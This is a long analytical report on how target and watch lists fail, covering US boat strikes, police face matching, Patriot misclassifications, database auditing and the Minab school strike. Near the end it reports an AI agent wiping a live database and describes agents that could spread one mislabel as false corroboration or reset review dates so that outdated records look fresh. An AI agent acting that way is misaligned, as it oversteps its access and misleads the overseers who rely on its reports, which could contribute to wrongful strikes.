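The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with "designated terrorist organizations". The Pentagon did not answer questions from The Intercept (2025) about what that term means or how a group becomes one. A later Intercept article, *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 “Designated Terrorist Organizations”* (2025), reports that a list of 24 groups is attached to a classified Justice Department opinion. The groups known so far include the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, the Colombian guerrilla force ELN, several groups linked to the Sinaloa cartel, and the Cártel de los Soles, which some experts regard as a system of corruption in Venezuela rather than an organisation.

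This list is separate from the State Department's. It includes groups the administration has not publicly designated, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station. Still, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cited the terrorist designations to defend the strikes. Congress designed those designations to block a group's money, bar its members from the country and make it a crime to support the group, and they do not authorise anyone to kill its members.

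The legal opinion is dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike, according to WOLA, a research and advocacy group on Latin America that calls the strikes extrajudicial executions. Lawyers may have given their advice orally before signing the opinion. In late July, Trump reportedly signed a secret order to use force against the groups, according to Just Security's timeline.

Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept how officials said they apply the list. The military may attack a boat if officials can show a connection between it and a listed group. Otherwise, the case goes to law enforcement, which stops the boat. She said the briefers gave little detail on what counts as a connection and admitted that they do not know the identities of everyone on board.

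Asked at a Senate hearing about striking boats without evidence of drugs, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that a classified order sets out "a variety of criteria" for a valid target and that he trusted commanders to follow it. The U.S. government (2026) quoted the exchange in a May court brief, along with Senator Kaine's remark that he had read the legal opinion but could not discuss it.

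In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack members of an enemy force without knowing their names. The dispute is therefore about whether an armed conflict exists and whether a boat's crew belong to the enemy force. The Intercept found no evidence that the groups known to be on the list were fighting the United States, and many experts in the law of war reject the claim that an armed conflict exists.

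The evidence that the boats carried drugs is stronger, though smuggling a cartel's drugs for pay does not by itself make someone a fighter. Six officials told The Intercept that, based on human sources and intercepted communications, they were highly confident that most or all of the boats carried drugs. AP investigated nine of the dead and found that they had been smuggling drugs. One was a local crime boss, but the others included labourers, a fisherman and a motorcycle taxi driver, and most were crewing such boats for the first or second time.

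Military briefers also admitted that they did not have enough evidence to hold or prosecute the survivors. So a connection to a listed group was enough for the government to attack people it could not have put on trial.

None of the ways to get off the other lists applies here, because the groups have no published reasons to respond to, and the crews do not learn that anyone has linked them to a group until they are attacked. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing to obtain the legal opinion, which members of Congress could read from mid-November 2025. The ACLU's case page, *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, says the opinion reportedly also claims to shield those who took part from prosecution. Both sides were still filing papers in November 2026.

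## What happens when the reference is a face or a radar signature?

A border officer can look up a name, but a man in a shopping street or an aircraft on a radar screen does not display one. Software can still search for them if somebody has stored measurements to compare them with, such as a library of faces, radar signals or flight paths. A record can then not only describe the wrong person or thing but also contain measurements that fit many others.

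### From a face to a score

The Court of Appeal's ruling in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) divides face matching into six stages. Police assemble a watch list of photographs, and cameras film passers-by. The software then finds each face in the footage, measures its features, compares them with those on the list, and gives each pair a similarity score. If the score passes the threshold, an officer sees both pictures and decides whether to send someone to stop the person.

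In most modern systems the measurements of a face are a string of several hundred numbers, called a template. The software has learned from examples to produce similar numbers for two pictures of the same person, and nobody chooses what each number stands for. Three numbers are enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose the template of a wanted man is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A common method multiplies each number by the one in the same position in the passer-by's template and adds the results:

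Passer-by A, with template (0.8, 0.6, 0): 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96

Passer-by B, with template (0, 0.6, 0.8): 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48

With a threshold of 0.64, A sets off an alert and B does not, though A may be a stranger with a similar face. The method requires templates scaled to the same length, as these are. Suppliers use different scales, so 0.64 may be strict in one product and loose in another. The Court of Appeal noted that manufacturers usually suggest a threshold but that most systems let the police choose their own.

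### Who may go on the list

South Wales Police used live face matching about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned 500,000 faces. The force made a new watch list each time, usually of 400 to 800 people and mainly from custody photographs. The lists included people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing people, and people "simply of possible interest" to the force for intelligence purposes. The last category could cover almost anyone.

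On 21 December 2017 the force parked a van with cameras in a Cardiff shopping street. One of its lists had 536 suspects on it, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. Three months later the force pointed cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, using a list that included people arrested there the year before. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued the force. He says the cameras captured him on both days.

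He lost at first but won on appeal in August 2020. The judges held that the scheme was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires of any interference with private life. The main reason, according to Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*, was that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, lists two further failings. The force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and it had not met its legal duty to consider equality, because it had never satisfied itself that the matching software was free of racial or sex bias.

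The ruling did not ban the cameras, and police forces could respond by writing clearer rules. London's Metropolitan Police published a new policy in September 2024, and two claimants challenged it. One of them, Shaun Thompson, had been wrongly matched that February near London Bridge. According to Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the software had matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson. The officers doubted they had the right man, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The police later agreed to pay him a settlement.

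The judges asked whether the new policy left officers so much discretion that its scope depended on their will rather than on the law. A professor of operational research had calculated for the claimants that police could still choose to use the cameras in almost any busy part of London. Local Government Lawyer reported that the court dismissed the challenge in April 2026, rejecting the arguments about when, where and against whom police may use the cameras. The claimants had not argued that the scheme was disproportionate. A force in England or Wales therefore needs clear published criteria, but neither the Bridges nor the Thompson case settled how many people a watch list may include.

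### London's figures

London's list is now more than 20 times as long as a typical South Wales one. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every use of the cameras, shows that the list grew from about 16,840 entries on 6 January to 18,560 on 16 October. The threshold was 0.64 throughout. In total, the log covers 295 deployments, about 4.6 million scanned faces and 2,878 alerts.

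About 1,500 of the alerts led to an arrest, and more than 1,000 led to no action. The log does not record why, but many people on the list are not wanted for arrest. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August, for example, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

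The force confirmed 17 false matches, or about one for every 270,000 faces. It also counted about 50 alerts as true without confirming them. If all of those were also false, the rate would be closer to one in 70,000.

A low rate of false matches does not guarantee useful alerts. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports the results of a British Transport Police trial. The table compares these results with London's log and the day in Cardiff.

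| Where and when | Faces scanned | Alerts | Known false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff shopping street, 21 December 2017 | Not stated | 10 | 2 |
| London streets, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | About 4.6 million | 2,878 | 17 |
| London railway stations, trial reported June 2026 | More than 330,000 | 1 | 1 |

The transport police had about as many false matches per face scanned as the Metropolitan Police. But the software found nobody on the transport police's list, so their only alert was wrong. The share of wrong alerts differed because of who was on each list and who walked past, and testing the software alone would not show this.

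London's low rate also depends on its threshold. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software that London and South Wales police were using. At a threshold of 0.60, the software found 89% of the listed people who walked past. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. The formula for list length predicts this tenfold rise. Police cannot tell from their log how many more wanted people the stricter setting of 0.64 misses, because nobody knows which listed people passed unnoticed.

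In the year to September 2025 the force recorded 10 false matches among more than three million faces, and eight of the 10 people were black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the passers-by were black. If 40% were, and the software were equally likely to falsely match anyone, the chance of eight or more out of 10 would be about 1%. It would reach 5% only if about half were black.

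Even a clear imbalance would not prove that the software is worse at recognising black faces, because the choice of people on the list also affects whom the software wrongly matches. To separate the two causes, the force would have to publish the make-up of the list and the crowds, or test the software on a balanced list.

Nearly all these numbers come from the police. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force reported "just one false alert" among almost half a million faces in a fixed-camera pilot in Croydon, but did not release the full evaluation.

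### UK law at the end of 2026

The UK still has no specific law on police face matching, so forces rely on general police powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office promised a specific law, under which police could use the technology only when they believe wanted people may be in the area. An independent watchdog would check compliance and could ask a court to stop a force from using it. Police would have to follow a new code of practice, and the software would need independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies.

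The announcement does not specify who may go on a watch list. The code of practice could settle that, but nobody has published a draft. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan on 17 November but said it lacked detail on how the government would measure necessity and proportionality. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also reported differences in practice between the forces he had observed. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

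The Home Office plans to use live face matching for immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that erroneous records could cause people to be wrongly flagged. Someone with a valid right to stay could be stopped because their immigration file is wrong, even if the software recognises their face correctly. Better matching would make that mistake more likely, as it would with outdated sites in a target database.

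### The European Union's rules

Since February 2025, the EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act has banned police from using real-time face recognition in public places except for three purposes. They may use it to look for missing people or specific victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

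Within those exceptions, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". They must limit when and where they use it and whom they search for, and they must assess its effect on fundamental rights. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Police in a member state can use the exceptions only after that state has passed a law allowing them.

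The Act's preamble adds that the reference database should be "appropriate for each use case". A preamble guides judges but does not create duties, and the phrase sets no limit on the length of a list or the age of its records. London's general list of 18,000 people would still be hard to fit within the rules, because police would have to explain why they were searching for each person in that place on that day. The Act also bans building face libraries by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its library.

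The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a soldier at a checkpoint could use a face library that the Act would forbid a police officer to use. If a police force later adopted the same system for ordinary policing, the Act would apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy and the quality of training data, until December 2027 at the latest. Most other police uses of face recognition count as high-risk. The proposal did not change the rules on real-time searches by police.

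### Radar libraries and target profiles

Weapons matched signals against stored libraries long before police cameras matched faces. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Harpy looks for radar transmitters. Its receiver measures an incoming signal's frequency, pulse length and pulse interval. If the measurements are close enough to the library's entry for an enemy radar, the munition dives at the source. The permitted difference works like the match threshold in face recognition.

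Suppose a library entry describes a coastal military radar that transmits at 9.4 gigahertz. Ships' navigation radars commonly use the same band, so a munition that checked only the frequency could attack a ferry. Checking the pulses as well would rule out many civilian ships. But some warships carry the same commercial navigation radars as ferries, and no setting can tell identical transmitters apart. The signal identifies only the type of equipment, so somebody must know from other sources who is using it.

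Radar libraries also become outdated when an enemy changes how its radars transmit, which is why armies keep some radar settings secret until a war starts. A munition will probably ignore a signal that isn't in its library, so an outdated radar entry tends to cause missed targets, whereas an outdated entry in a database of buildings can cause wrongful strikes.

The ICRC calls the stored description that triggers an autonomous weapon a "target profile". It describes what a kind of target looks like to a sensor, wherever the target is, whereas a record in a target database might give the location of one missile store. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the exact target and may not know what it will be. A simple example is a landmine, whose profile is a certain weight on its trigger, so either a soldier or a child can match it.

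### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air defences also classify what they detect, usually from how it moves. The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects by radar and sorts them into aircraft and several kinds of missile. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after misclassifying them.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. As the aircraft descended towards the battery, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

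A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from many countries. They were so broad that they also matched a Tornado jet coming in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

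The broad criteria were one of several causes. The Tornado's transponder, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with other units. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A working transponder might have saved the aircraft even with the same criteria.

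The next day, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery that was tracking his plane for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at its radar. On 2 April another Patriot battery classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had faced nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many aircraft, a profile that almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile could still make that mistake more than once in a month. If all nine missiles count as correct targets, two of Patriot's 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The board found that operators ran the system largely automatically, and it recommended more human control.

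A tighter profile also puts the battery's crew at risk, because the system may fail to recognise a real missile. The right width depends on which missiles the enemy has and how many friendly aircraft are in the area, so a profile that suits one war may be dangerous in the next. Somebody therefore has to review the criteria before each operation, much as South Wales Police made a new watch list for each event.

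### How accurately does software recognise objects?

A few measurements can describe a flight path but not a truck or launcher in a photograph, so image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures, which serve as its reference database. The accuracy figures that critics cited against Maven after Minab, about 60% overall, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. They describe software at least two years old, and image recognition has improved quickly since, so the current rate is probably higher. The Pentagon has published little that would show by how much.

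Learned profiles can also fail when the images they are applied to differ from the training images. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles. Its designers had trained it on images taken at a slant, but it was then used on images taken from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," he said in remarks quoted by Air Force Times, and he blamed the choice of training data.

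If the software gives wrong answers the same high confidence scores as right ones, raising the threshold does not filter them out. Testers can check for this by comparing the scores with how often the software is right, provided that the test images come from the sensor troops will use and the place where they will use it.

An enemy can deliberately make recognition harder. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds drones for Ukraine, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets there because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives against forces in the open.

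### Proposals to limit the types of target

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks are held under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons and work by consensus. In 2023 a group of government experts agreed that, where necessary to comply with the law of war, states must limit the types of targets such weapons can engage and how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. The group then had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The chair's 2025 draft still included limits on target types.

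The ICRC has proposed stricter limits. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radar stations. That would rule out profiles for objects like lorries, whose military status depends on who is using them at the time. A strong reason for the proposed ban is that sensor data may not distinguish a person who has stopped fighting or surrendered from one who has not.

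The ICRC's rule would not have prevented the Patriot shoot-downs. The target profile was for an anti-radiation missile, which is military by nature, but it also matched a Tornado. States would also need to agree on how narrow a profile must be and how to test it. The rule covers only weapons that choose their own targets, so it would not have applied to the missile that hit the school in Minab, which flew to coordinates officers had set in advance.

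## Can a target list be audited?

The missile that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates from a database record. Anyone with that record and a recent satellite picture could have seen that the two did not match. Auditors can check lists of fixed sites this way if the records are detailed enough and someone with clearance can draw a sample. Lists of people are harder to check because a picture can't show whether a person belongs to an armed group.

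### What a record needs to hold

A new picture can show that a label is wrong. Auditors also need the record's history to find out how the error arose and whether other records have the same fault. The table gives invented entries for the imagined compound that the navy left in 2019.

| Item | Entry for the compound | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One satellite image | Whether a second, independent source exists |
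| Date of the evidence | June 2012 | How old the knowledge is |
| Last reviewer and date | A named analyst, who reread the file in May 2024 | Whom to ask, and whether that person looked at anything new |
| Reason for the label | Trucks carrying missiles entered the yard one morning | Whether "naval missile storage" follows from what the analyst saw |
| History of changes | Same label since 2012; one comment, from 2020, with no reply | Whether anyone objected, and what happened next |
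| Frozen copy of the screen at approval | Ranked 14th, with no evidence date on display | What the approving officer could have known |

The evidence date and the review date can be many years apart. Kaine wrote to the defense secretary that the Minab school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. If so, its record may have had a recent review date and very old evidence, and a search for records without a recent review would have missed it.

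The frozen copy is necessary because the database keeps changing after a strike. Analysts correct the label, new reports alter the ranking, and the supplier updates the software, so an investigator who opens the record a month later sees something different from what was on screen at the time. Copies for the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran by early April would fit on a phone, taking up 65 gigabytes if each copy is 5 megabytes. To make later edits detectable, the command could run each copy through a hash function, which turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector outside the command could hold the codes without seeing the targets. The Pentagon has not said whether Maven keeps such copies.

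Each record also needs an owner who knows about it. *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, describes records that had no such owner. The National Counterterrorism Center had treated information from the Drug Enforcement Administration and the US office of Interpol as requests to list people, and had recorded those two bodies as the source. Neither body knew this, so neither updated or removed the records.

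### How many records to check

Suppose an auditor draws 300 records at random from a database of 10,000, checks each against the real site, and finds no errors. The database may still contain many. If a share p of the records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none of them is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records in a target list are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors. An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample, and accepts a one-in-20 risk of being wrong, can therefore rule out an error rate above 1%. But a list of 10,000 records could still contain about 100 errors.

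If 50 of a database's 10,000 records are wrong, an error rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance (0.995^300) of containing no errors, and the database would pass the audit. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 600. The sample size needed for a 5% chance is roughly 3 divided by the error rate the auditor wants to detect, so a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 records.

A random sample of 600 records measures the error rate of a million-record database almost as precisely as that of a 10,000-record one. At two hours a record, 20 reviewers working ten hours a day would finish the sample in six days. If all 13,000 targets in Iran had come from a database with an error rate of half a per cent, and nobody had rechecked them, about 65 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place.

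The formula assumes that reviewers spot every error in the sample, but analysts reportedly looked at pictures of the Minab school and missed the signs. If reviewers catch only seven errors in ten, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.4%. Auditors can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors in the sample, for example by attaching a military label to 50 buildings they know to be civilian, and counting how many the reviewers find.

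### Which records to check first

A random sample is the right way to estimate an error rate, but it finds errors slowly. Suppose reviewers checked 9,000 of the 10,000 records a year ago and have not checked the other 1,000 for 14 years. At the invented rate of 0.5% of sites turning civilian each year, about 45 of the recently checked records and 68 of the others would be stale. A random sample of 300 from the whole list would turn up three or four stale records, compared with about 20 in a sample of 300 from the records not checked for 14 years.

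The auditor can't apply the second result to the whole database, because old records are more often wrong than the rest. Drawing 150 records from each group solves this. If 10 old records and one recent record are wrong, the estimate is 67 errors among the old records and 60 among the recent ones, or about 1.3% overall. Combining the samples without weighting them by group size would give 11 errors in 300, or 3.7%, which is nearly three times too high.

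Before the Iran war, analysts apparently prioritized updates to target records by military threat. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report for China's state news agency that relays CNN's sources, describes heavy pressure from Pentagon leaders to supply targets quickly. Analysts first updated "high-level" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which threatened US forces most directly. Many lower-level records, including the school's, were not updated before the war, and some contained intelligence that was ten years old. This order made sense for protecting troops, and a launcher's position goes out of date within days. But it gave the lowest priority to old, quiet sites, where a building was most likely to have changed its use.

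The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that US target data for Syria was already sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s.

### Audits of watch lists and gang files

No published audit gives an error rate for MIDB, the main US target database, but auditors have sampled entries from lists of people. The results below come from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) and the California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), which covers the state's shared police gang database.

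| What the auditors checked | Sample | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FBI terrorism investigations | 216 | In 32 (15%), agents had not listed somebody they should have |
| FBI cases where agents had found a new passport number or similar detail | 12 | In 8 (67%), they had not updated the list |
| Closed FBI cases | 85 | In 7 (8%), the person was wrongly still listed; in 61 (72%), removal was late |
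| People listed by three FBI field offices under outdated or non-terrorism case codes | 101 | For 59 (58%), the FBI had closed the case or could not justify the listing |
| Records of the same kind from FBI headquarters | 39 | For 31 (79%), the same |
| People in CalGang | 100 | For 13, police lacked adequate support |
| Reasons police had entered for listing those 100 people | 563 | For 131 (23%), police lacked adequate support |

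The samples were small and came from three FBI field offices and four Californian police agencies. Even if the 85 closed cases were a random sample, the true share of people wrongly left on the list could be between about 4% and 16%.

The rows on case codes show how much auditors can find by sampling records that look suspect. Nearly 24,000 (35%) of the 68,669 identities that the FBI had contributed to the list carried a code that was obsolete or unrelated to terrorism. The auditors took this as a warning sign and sampled those records separately. The 59 people whose listing field offices could not justify had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two were dead, and screening staff had encountered ten of the others, or their records, a total of 49 times.

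The American Civil Liberties Union misread the 35% in its press release *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, inferring that "hundreds of thousands of people" were wrongly identified as terrorists. The 35% was the share of FBI records with a suspicious code, and some of those records were sound. If the field offices' 58% held for all 24,000 records with such a code, about 20% of the FBI's records were unjustified. With the headquarters figure of 79%, the share would be 28%. At the time, the whole list covered about 400,000 people, but other agencies had nominated most of them, and the inspector general had not tested those agencies' records. An error rate of a fifth or more is still very high for a list that can get someone detained at a border.

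Sampling a list cannot reveal missing entries, the kind of error in the first row of the table. The auditors found the missing people by starting with the FBI's case files and looking for each suspect on the list. Similarly, an auditor who checks every hospital on a no-strike list will not find a school that nobody entered, so the audit has to start with the protected sites in the town and look for each one on the list.

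In California, the auditors' computer scan of every CalGang record found impossible entries, such as the babies whom police had listed as gang members. It also found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit, over 250 of them by more than a century. Such a scan takes little effort and would suit the rule that US commands must set a maximum age for target intelligence, since one mistyped date can keep a record in a database indefinitely. But it catches only obvious errors. To find others, the auditors compared a sample of records with the original police files. Sonoma County's sheriff, for example, had listed a man partly for admitting gang membership when he was booked into jail. The file showed that he had denied it and asked to stay with the general jail population.

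CalGang's own committee had audited less than 1% of the records, and it heard the results only as oral reports, with no written record. The lack of a written record is the more serious failing, because an audit of 600 records drawn at random from 100,000 would still be useful.

Both sets of auditors could test only whether the files supported an entry, not whether it was true. Some of the 13 people whose entries lacked support may have been gang members, and some of the other 87 may not have been. Before auditors could check a list like Lavender's, which has scores instead of files, someone would have to write down the reason for each name.

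An audit also needs a follow-up. California law requires agencies that have not carried out a recommendation within a year to explain why or say when they will, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-130 Recommendations*. The Justice Department's inspector general followed up on the watch list in a partly redacted audit of March 2014. Courthouse News reported that some areas had improved greatly since 2009, but that the FBI still typically took 44 business days to list people who were not under investigation and about 78 days to remove them. These delays don't show whether the list had become more accurate.

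### Secrecy and pace

Target databases are secret, but inspectors have audited the intelligence behind the watch list, which is also secret. The inspector general of the office that oversees US intelligence led the joint project that included the 2008 review. The inspectors general of the four agencies that a US command asks to vet its targets all took part, so the offices that would have to audit MIDB have already examined a sensitive list together.

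Auditors could publish their results without naming any site. A statement such as "We checked 600 records, 9 were wrong, and half of the evidence was more than six years old" would give an enemy very little information, but Congress could use it to judge whether commanders should rely on the database.

But clearance does not guarantee access. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command, which runs the war against Iran, had begun using classification powers meant for highly sensitive material to withhold even basic planning details from other parts of the military. An inspector would need a legal right to draw the sample, so that the command under inspection could not choose the records. The inspector would also need protection from dismissal, which members of the federal board that reviewed the watch lists turned out to lack.

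The pace of war is a problem mainly for audits that start too late. The United States had years to sample its records on Iran, and checking a sample of 600 takes days. Once a war begins, commanders may see any pause as a loss. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

A small audit could still run alongside the strikes. Suppose a separate team draws 20 of each day's 340 targets at random and checks them against new pictures before the attack. At two hours per target, that is a day's work for four people. If 2.5% of the targets were wrong, the team would have a 92% chance of finding at least one error within five days, and commanders could then stop strikes on targets with similar records. The audit would not protect most of the people at risk in those five days, but in Iran it could have covered the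 remaining 33 days.

### Checks from outside

Journalists and researchers have no access to the list, but they can examine satellite pictures of the places on it. A picture of the Minab school from December 2025, two or three months before the strike, apparently shows many people playing in the yard, as 袁 also relays. It would have been an auditor's best available evidence, but outsiders looked for it only after the attack because they didn't know the building was on a list.

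Casualty records have the same limit, and they cover only the places that forces hit. They can still be accurate enough to test an official account. Airwars looked for independent sources on each of the 156 people whom the Minab prosecutor had counted as dead, and found them for 152.

Researchers can look for patterns in records from a whole campaign. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares harm in Somalia before and after the Pentagon introduced Project Maven there. Civilian deaths rose, but the comparison can't isolate the software's effect, because commanders may also have carried out more strikes or followed looser rules. The comparison still puts the burden of proof on officials who say that AI reduces harm, since they hold the strike files that could settle the question.

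### Automatic comparison with public maps

Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. The check would be simple, since the software would only need to look for a school, clinic or shop at the coordinates of each record with a military code and flag any it found.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are wrong, and public maps show the true use of 60 of those sites. Suppose the software also flags 3% of the correct records, because a map is out of date or a shop stands next door. Reviewers would get 357 flags, 60 of them real errors, and the other 40 errors would go unflagged. Checking the flags at two hours each would take 20 people less than four days, compared with 100 days for the whole database.

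The number of remaining errors would depend on the country. The Minab school was easy to find online, but a village clinic in a poor region may appear on no map. Armed forces could also add a false school to a public map to protect an arms depot. A person should therefore recheck each flagged target before it is removed from the list.

Albergotti's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the Minab error, because software could have found the public information that analysts missed. That is plausible for a site as visible online as this one. But nobody has published a test of such software on a sample of real target records that reports how many errors it found and how many it missed.

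### The Pentagon's changes and its AI agents

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's September 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public sources and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

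Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags the fishing cooperative and an officer drops the target, MIDB may still list the site as a missile store and pass that label to every other system that draws on it. The analyst's 2019 note on the Minab school never reached the official database either. MARS, the replacement for MIDB, was meant to make updating easier, but Defense One (2024) reported that it would not be fully working until 2026, about a year late. Both databases were in use by the time of the war, and CNN's sources said both displayed warnings that the Iranian records needed updating.

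The DIA, which runs them, began a 90-day project in August to build its first agency-wide AI platform (Edwards, 2026, *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA’s AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*). It is adopting the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to data and tools. The protocol could help connect separate databases if the agency uses it for that purpose.

The Pentagon's larger plan is Agent Network, which it announced in June 2026. It will use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, to continuously scan intelligence feeds and offer commanders options "within seconds", according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026). The Pentagon says the agents will not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and Lumbra are among the main contractors. *Department of Defense Launches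 AI Agent Network to Accelerate Military Intelligence* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

The public description offers little support for The Decoder's view that the plan is a move towards the automatic checks that targeting experts want. The Pentagon announced the project in January, before the Minab strike, and its stated purpose is to produce options faster. Central Command, whose records failed, is not one of the three partner commands. Agents that can search every feed could also look for outdated records, but someone would have to assign them that task and measure how well they did it.

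The main objection is that agents may spread errors faster than people can find them. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays reports that Maven copied the database's wrong label for the school. With several agents, repetition of one mistake can look like corroboration. Suppose an agent reads the compound's record and writes a summary of the harbour that mentions a missile store. Another agent reads both the record and the summary and tells the officer that two sources agree. The officer could only find out that both rely on one picture from 2012 if the source of each statement had been logged.

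Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had watched AI agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database, and said the danger was a confident agent "without a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call". A defence intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

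The same article cites an objection from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argued in July 2025 that a language model can do only limited computation for each word it produces, so it is bound to make things up when a task needs more. This matters less for checking target records than for planning a campaign, because comparing a label with a map takes little computation. An agent can also hand heavy calculations to an ordinary program.

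A more practical risk is that agents could make old records look new. If an agent scans every record each night and updates its review date, no record will reach the age at which staff must remove it from the list, even if its newest evidence is a picture from 2012. The age limit would work only if the software measured a record's age from the date of its newest evidence and agents could not change that date without adding newer evidence.

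## Should oversight focus on the lists or on the models?

Some oversight rules cover both the list and the software, such as a rule that software may not reset the age of a record. Most people who have written about the Minab strike would start with one or the other, though some think that both miss the main fault. The choice of where to start matters because few people are available to do the work. GAO found that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026 (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

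### The case for starting with the lists

In a Guardian essay, Baker blames the people who failed to update a database. If the DIA had corrected the record, the school should have dropped off the target list even with Maven unchanged. Officers without Maven could still have used the outdated record to send a missile to the school, much as an officer working from three maps led aircraft to the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

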